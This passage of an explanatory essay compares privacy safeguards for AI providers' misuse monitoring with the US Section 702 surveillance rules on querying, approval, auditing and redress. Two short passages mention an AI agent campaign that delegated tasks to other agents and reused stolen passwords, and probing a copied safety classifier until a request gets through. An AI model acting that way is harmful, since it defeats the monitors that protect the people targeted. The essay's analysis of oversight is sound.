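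Manufacturers can often fix flaws like Foreshadow with updates. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers, but less reassuring for one who fears the company running the data centre, whose staff can reach the machines. An enclave still makes misuse much harder, because a curious employee who could once have typed a query now has to tamper with a server.

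Software updates cause a more ordinary problem because each one changes the measurements. A provider that updates its scanner weekly will ask customers to accept 52 new hashes a year. A customer that accepts them automatically gets little protection, and one that takes a month to check each update may leave security holes open. Tetali lists updates among the challenges for these designs, along with appeals and incidents.

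A useful attestation would cover the model and its instructions as well as the program that runs them. If the hardware measures the program before it loads its instructions from a separate file, the provider can rewrite those instructions without changing the hash.

Closed code is harder to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting customers audit how a program handles their data but treat this as optional. They acknowledge that customers who can't audit the program have to trust the model's owner. Providers have a good reason for secrecy, because an attacker with a copy of the classifier could test requests on it until one got through.

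Apple takes a more open approach with Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from its phones and computers. It publishes the software for outsiders to inspect, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. A provider of safety monitoring could do the same for part of its system, publishing the code that controls what leaves the enclave while keeping the classifier secret. Outsiders could then confirm that only a category and a severity came out, but they couldn't check what the classifier labeled "cyber misuse".

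### When the customer is the wrongdoer

In the stolen-key example, the firm wants to catch the thief. If the firm itself is running the attack, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends the alert to the attacker. An honest firm may also fail to act on an alert because its security team is overworked or its managers don't want to report an embarrassing incident. Help Net Security notes that the customer now has to provide the staff to review alerts.

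This is worrying because of attacks like the one Anthropic described in September, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. The attack targeted roughly 50 organisations (Pogorelec summarises the report). People who run such attacks are unlikely to report themselves.

Anthropic relies partly on choosing its customers. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* explains that an organisation must apply and Anthropic must confirm its eligibility. The new monitoring adds to the older safeguards, which screen each request separately. Many regulated firms told Anthropic that only their own staff could review flagged conversations, because strict rules govern who may see legal files or drug safety reports.

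These are good reasons to trust that a large bank is not a front for extortionists, but weaker reasons to trust each of its 50,000 employees, one of whom may be the manager who reads the alerts.

OpenAI's design deals with a guilty customer better because the customer can't stop the signal from reaching OpenAI. But OpenAI has to decide what to do without seeing the conversations. A security-testing firm could trigger the same alert as a criminal gang. The firm can clear itself by sharing its conversations, but it can't easily refuse to share them if its account depends on the outcome. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

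A guilty customer could also delete or edit the conversations in its own storage. To detect this, a provider could keep a hash of each record, computed with a secret random number so that nobody could work out short messages by guessing. The provider would notice if a record changed or disappeared, but it couldn't read the record.

Cryptography also allows a third party to share control of the stored safety records. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a key into three shares so that any two can rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. The customer, the provider and an independent reviewer could each hold a share of the key to the records. The provider couldn't open a conversation alone, but if it suspected the customer of a serious crime, it could ask the reviewer to help open the flagged conversation without the customer's consent. However, banks and law firms would have to let an outsider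 read confidential files, which many of the firms that helped design Anthropic's system had told the company they couldn't accept.

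## Procedural limits: reasons, approval, logs and outside review

Even if one person holds the data and another holds the keys, someone must still decide when opening a conversation is justified. The best evidence on how such decisions go wrong comes from Section 702, the US surveillance law whose oversight court approved the NSA's automated processing. The law's rules for searching stored messages are unusually detailed, and officials have published many violations of them.

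FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues for now. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court approved the programme for another year in March, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill.

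### Three sets of procedures

Each year under Section 702, the court reviews the kinds of intelligence the government wants to collect, along with three sets of procedures, but it doesn't approve individual targets.

Targeting procedures control whose messages the agencies collect. An NSA analyst must conclude that the target is a foreigner outside the United States and write down facts suggesting that the target is likely to have or send foreign intelligence. The agency then collects messages to and from a selector, such as the target's email address. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to these targets.

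Minimisation procedures are rules for deleting, masking or not sharing data about people who are not the object of a search. Querying procedures apply when an analyst searches messages that the agency already holds. With a few exceptions, such as testing, every query has to meet three conditions:

1. The analyst's purpose is to find foreign intelligence.
2. The analyst has specific facts suggesting that the query will find some.
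3. The terms are narrow enough to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily.

Suppose an analyst has evidence that an engineer in Ohio is selling missile designs to a foreign target. A search for the engineer's email address would meet all three conditions. A search for everyone at the engineer's company would have the same purpose but would probably fail the other two conditions.

The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025, it rejected a proposal to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not explicitly include the law's stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

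### Reasons, approval and narrow terms

Requiring analysts to write down a reason before they search stops them from looking first and inventing a justification afterwards. Requiring someone else's approval means the analyst isn't the only judge of that reason. Limiting the query's scope keeps a justified search of one person from exposing others.

The FBI's history shows why all three are necessary. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 describes a search for information about more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst believed foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence. *FBI Section 702 query violations* describes more than 20,000 queries about people affiliated with groups suspected of involvement in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January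 2021. The Justice Department later decided that these queries were unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Senior FBI officials blamed confusion about the standard.

FBI systems had also made improper searches easy by including Section 702 data by default. A 2024 law now requires users to choose to include it. Before searching for an American's data, FBI staff must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or attorney. An attorney must approve any "batch job", which runs many queries together. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, searches aimed at elected officials, political candidates or the media need approval from the FBI's deputy director.

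The choice of approver probably matters, because a supervisor who wants the case solved has less reason to refuse than an attorney who doesn't work on it. After the 2024 law passed, the FBI let only attorneys approve searches for Americans' data, although the law also allowed supervisors to. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, notes that compliance improved afterwards. The FBI had considered letting supervisors approve some searches but decided against it for the time being.

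### What the yearly counts measure

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans' data | What the FBI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every query |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | Every query |
| 2022, recounted | 119,383 | Each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

The new counting rule reduced the 2022 figure by about two-fifths, though the FBI's searches were the same. Under this rule, an email address that agents search a hundred times counts once, while a person with ten phone numbers and email addresses in total can count ten times. If a batch job contains 50 terms and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many Americans the FBI searched for.

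But the 90 per cent fall between 2023 and 2024 happened under the same counting rule, so it needs another explanation, most obviously the new approval requirements. ODNI also credits technical controls and the caution of individual staff. The figure then rose by a third in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. The FBI gave no reason for the rise in its letter to Congress, according to The Record.

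Compliance has improved too. According to HSToday, FBI auditors found that 82 per cent of queries followed the rules before reforms in 2021 and 2022, and 96 per cent did afterwards. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the latest figure at 98.9 per cent. The FBI suspends an employee's access to the raw data after any violation, pending a review.

Some useful searches may have disappeared along with the improper ones. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, told CyberScoop that two oversight bodies had wondered whether the FBI was now too cautious. An agent who risks losing access over a mistake may decide not to check whether foreign hackers have targeted a hospital. The counts don't measure how often this happens.

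### Minimisation and reuse

Minimisation limits the harm to people whose messages the agencies didn't set out to collect. In intelligence reports, analysts usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person". Officials at other agencies can ask for the name if they need it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure. The masked names in that report may well have belonged to the victims.

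Masking hides a person's name from the recipient of a report. The analyst who wrote the report has already read the messages, and the name remains in the database, where later queries can retrieve it.

Limits on reuse prevent data collected for one purpose from becoming a general police archive. The FBI used to be allowed to search Section 702 data just to find evidence of an ordinary crime. The 2024 law bans this except to help prevent death or serious injury, or to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence. Searches to meet those duties rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025. They can help defendants, who are entitled to some of the evidence the government holds.

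The ban applies only to searches designed *solely* to find evidence of a crime. An agent with a foreign intelligence purpose can run the query and may still be able to pass on any evidence it finds of an unrelated crime. The ban is weaker than Orin Kerr's proposal for warrants, which would ordinarily bar agents from using anything outside the warrant's terms.

### Searches missing from the log

Searchers can't hide a query if they can't alter the log. An outside audit catches bad reasons that both the searcher and the approver accepted. The Justice Department must audit every FBI search for Americans' data within 180 days, which seems close to ideal.

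An FBI tool that let staff pick out people in contact with foreign targets didn't record the selections as queries, so they were missing from the yearly counts and auditors had no list of them to check. The Brennan Center, citing press reports about the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on such filters, says the FBI was still using another one with the same problem after it switched off the first, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

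Gerstell defends these selections by saying that most would probably have complied anyway, because they narrowed the results of searches that already complied. This seems too generous, because a good reason to read a foreign target's messages isn't automatically a reason to single out one of the Americans who wrote to him. Gerstell also concedes that there is no data to settle the matter.

A compliance rate can be almost meaningless if searches are missing from the log. If 98.9 per cent of the 7,413 logged searches followed the rules, about 80 did not. Suppose staff also ran 5,000 unlogged searches and a fifth of them were improper. The auditors would still report 98.9 per cent, but the true compliance rate would be about 91 per cent, with more than 1,000 violations.

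An auditor therefore needs to check both that each entry in the log is justified and that the log is complete. To check completeness, the database itself can record every message it releases, whichever tool requested it, and the auditor can compare that record with the log of approved queries. The auditor could also run a few test searches through each tool and see whether they appear in the log.

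Disagreements over definitions can also delay oversight. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes how poor communication and disputes between FBI lawyers and Justice Department overseers about basic terms in the law delayed the reporting of violations to the court.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that when the Justice Department audits the FBI, it is auditing part of itself. The surveillance court is independent, but it relies heavily on what the government reports, and the public often can't see its conclusions. The government was supposed to publish the March ruling within 180 days. That deadline passed on 13 September, and two senators then accused the administration of breaking the law, according to *Senators* (2026).

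### Notice and redress

People can't challenge a search unless they know it happened. The US government has to tell criminal defendants if it plans to use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance against them. It did so in six criminal proceedings in 2025, a figure that covers Section 702 and several other surveillance powers. If the FBI searches an American's messages but doesn't bring charges, that person will normally never find out.

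Redress lets someone who was wronged have the search reviewed and its effects corrected. Since 2022, people in qualifying foreign countries have been able to complain about US surveillance without first proving that it affected them. A reviewer can order a remedy, such as deletion, but the complainant doesn't learn whether any agency collected their messages.

### Whether each query needs its own justification

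Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident, did eventually receive notice. Agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) recounts that he was already in prison when the government revealed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, keeping the right to appeal.

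In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the government doesn't need a warrant to collect Americans' messages to lawful foreign targets. But it considered a later search of those messages for a particular American to be a separate event, which had to be reasonable in itself. Otherwise, it warned, the programme would begin to look "more like a dragnet" and its queries "more like a general warrant". It sent the case back to the district court to find out what searches agents had run.

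The district court's ruling, which became public in January 2025, went further. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Lawful possession of something doesn't always include the right to search it. For example, police who seize a phone during an arrest generally need a warrant to look through it.
2. A query about an American is therefore a search of its own and presumptively needs a warrant.
3. An exception for foreign intelligence applies if the purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would probably hinder the investigation.
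4. The agents had the right kind of purpose, but they ran their queries over many months, and the government couldn't explain how seeking a warrant would have hindered them.
5. The queries therefore violated the Fourth Amendment.

Hasbajrami stayed in prison because the court found that the agents had relied in good faith on approved procedures. A second appeal was pending in March 2026.

The surveillance court took the opposite view in 2024, holding that queries are not separate events under the Fourth Amendment and that a court should judge the programme as a whole. Targeting keeps most irrelevant people out of the database, minimisation removes or hides more of their data, and the querying rules require a foreign intelligence purpose. The court found that, with these protections, national security outweighed the remaining intrusion. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* supports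 this view, arguing that a phone can reveal someone's entire life, while a Section 702 database usually holds only the part that involves a foreign target.

That is a fair point about most Americans, but someone whose brother abroad is a target could have years of family messages in the database. The whole-programme view also depends on the agencies following their procedures. The court reportedly found in March 2026 that they were not doing so, though it approved the programme for another year. The Second Circuit's approach seems stronger to me because judges consider whether there was a good reason to search for a particular person, which a review of the procedures can't establish.

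*Chatrie* helps Hasbajrami somewhat because the Supreme Court treated access to even two hours of location data as a search. But the police in that case were obtaining the data for the first time, while the FBI already had Hasbajrami's messages.

The more serious, practical objection to warrants is that intelligence agencies often search for an American's name as a first step, before they have probable cause. One compromise would let them run the query but require a warrant to read the results. ODNI's figures suggest that fewer than four in ten of the FBI's searches for Americans return anything, so this rule might have applied to at most about 2,800 of the 7,413 search terms in 2025. Courts could probably manage that number, with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent.

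### The European list

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights examined Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic. It held that the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting messages to selecting, reading and sharing them, so the law needs "end-to-end safeguards". The table below lists the eight things that the court said a country's law must define.

Britain lost on three points. A government minister had authorised the interception instead of an independent body. The applications for warrants didn't describe the categories of selectors that analysts would use. Analysts could also use selectors linked to a particular person, such as email addresses, without prior internal approval.

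The court accepted that a remedy could be effective even if people weren't told they had been surveilled, as long as anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to an independent body.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who partly dissented, thought the majority had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He objected that bulk interception treats everyone as a potential suspect, and that the court had made it normal by accepting it in principle. He was right that the eight requirements mostly concern how a state runs bulk interception, leaving it wide discretion over whether to do so. Lord Camden had refused a similar compromise over general warrants in *Entick*. Still, a ban would have prevented states from discovering threats they didn't already know to look for, and the safeguards were strict enough that Britain failed them.

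### How provider rules compare

The European court's list is a useful checklist for anyone who stores and searches other people's messages, although it binds states, not AI companies. The last column covers Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for business customers.

| What the law must define | Section 702 | Anthropic's 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for bulk interception | Listed types of foreign intelligence | Finding misuse of its most capable models |
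| Whose messages it may cover | Foreign targets and people in contact with them | Everyone using those models under the rule |
| How authorisation works | A court approves the procedures each year | The company decides |
| How staff select, read and use messages | Three-part standard, written reason and prior approval for FBI searches about Americans | A small set of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
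| Precautions when sharing messages | Masking and limits on sharing | None stated in the rule |
| Time limits and deletion | Retention and deletion rules | 30 days, unless flagged or legally required |
| Independent supervision | The surveillance court and Congress | None stated |
| Independent review afterwards | The court and the inspector general | None stated, though the company keeps a tamper-proof log |

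Anthropic does well on storage and logging. Its thirty-day storage period is far shorter than the years intelligence agencies can keep messages, and eligible customers can get access logs, a form of notice that Section 702 doesn't offer. But these logs cover human access, so they might not show that someone had changed what the automated systems look for.

The rule doesn't specify whether a reviewer must write down a reason, whether a second person has to approve it, or how much of a user's history the reviewer may open. It describes retention as part of the company's safety work but doesn't rule out using the stored conversations for other kinds of investigation. Anthropic may have stricter internal rules on all these points, but its customers can't hold it to rules they haven't seen.

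OpenAI publishes somewhat more about what happens after a flag, and it lets banned users appeal, which is a form of redress. But appeals don't help users whose chats a reviewer read and then dismissed, because the company's published process doesn't include telling them that their chats were read.

No outside body appears to routinely audit AI companies' searches of user data and publish the results. Neither the audit of Anthropic's research pilot nor METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack checked why employees had opened people's conversations. European data protection regulators can demand a company's records, but investigating after a complaint is very different from checking every search, as the Justice Department must do when the FBI searches for an American.

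Many of Anthropic's business customers objected to outsiders reading their files, but an auditor could do most of this work without reading any. The log could record which employee accessed an account, when, for what stated reason and how many messages they saw. The auditor would need to read only a small sample of conversations, perhaps from customers who had agreed to it, to check that the reasons were true. A provider could also publish how many accounts its staff access each year. US intelligence agencies already publish comparable figures for a mostly secret programme, so AI companies can hardly argue that such numbers are too sensitive to release.
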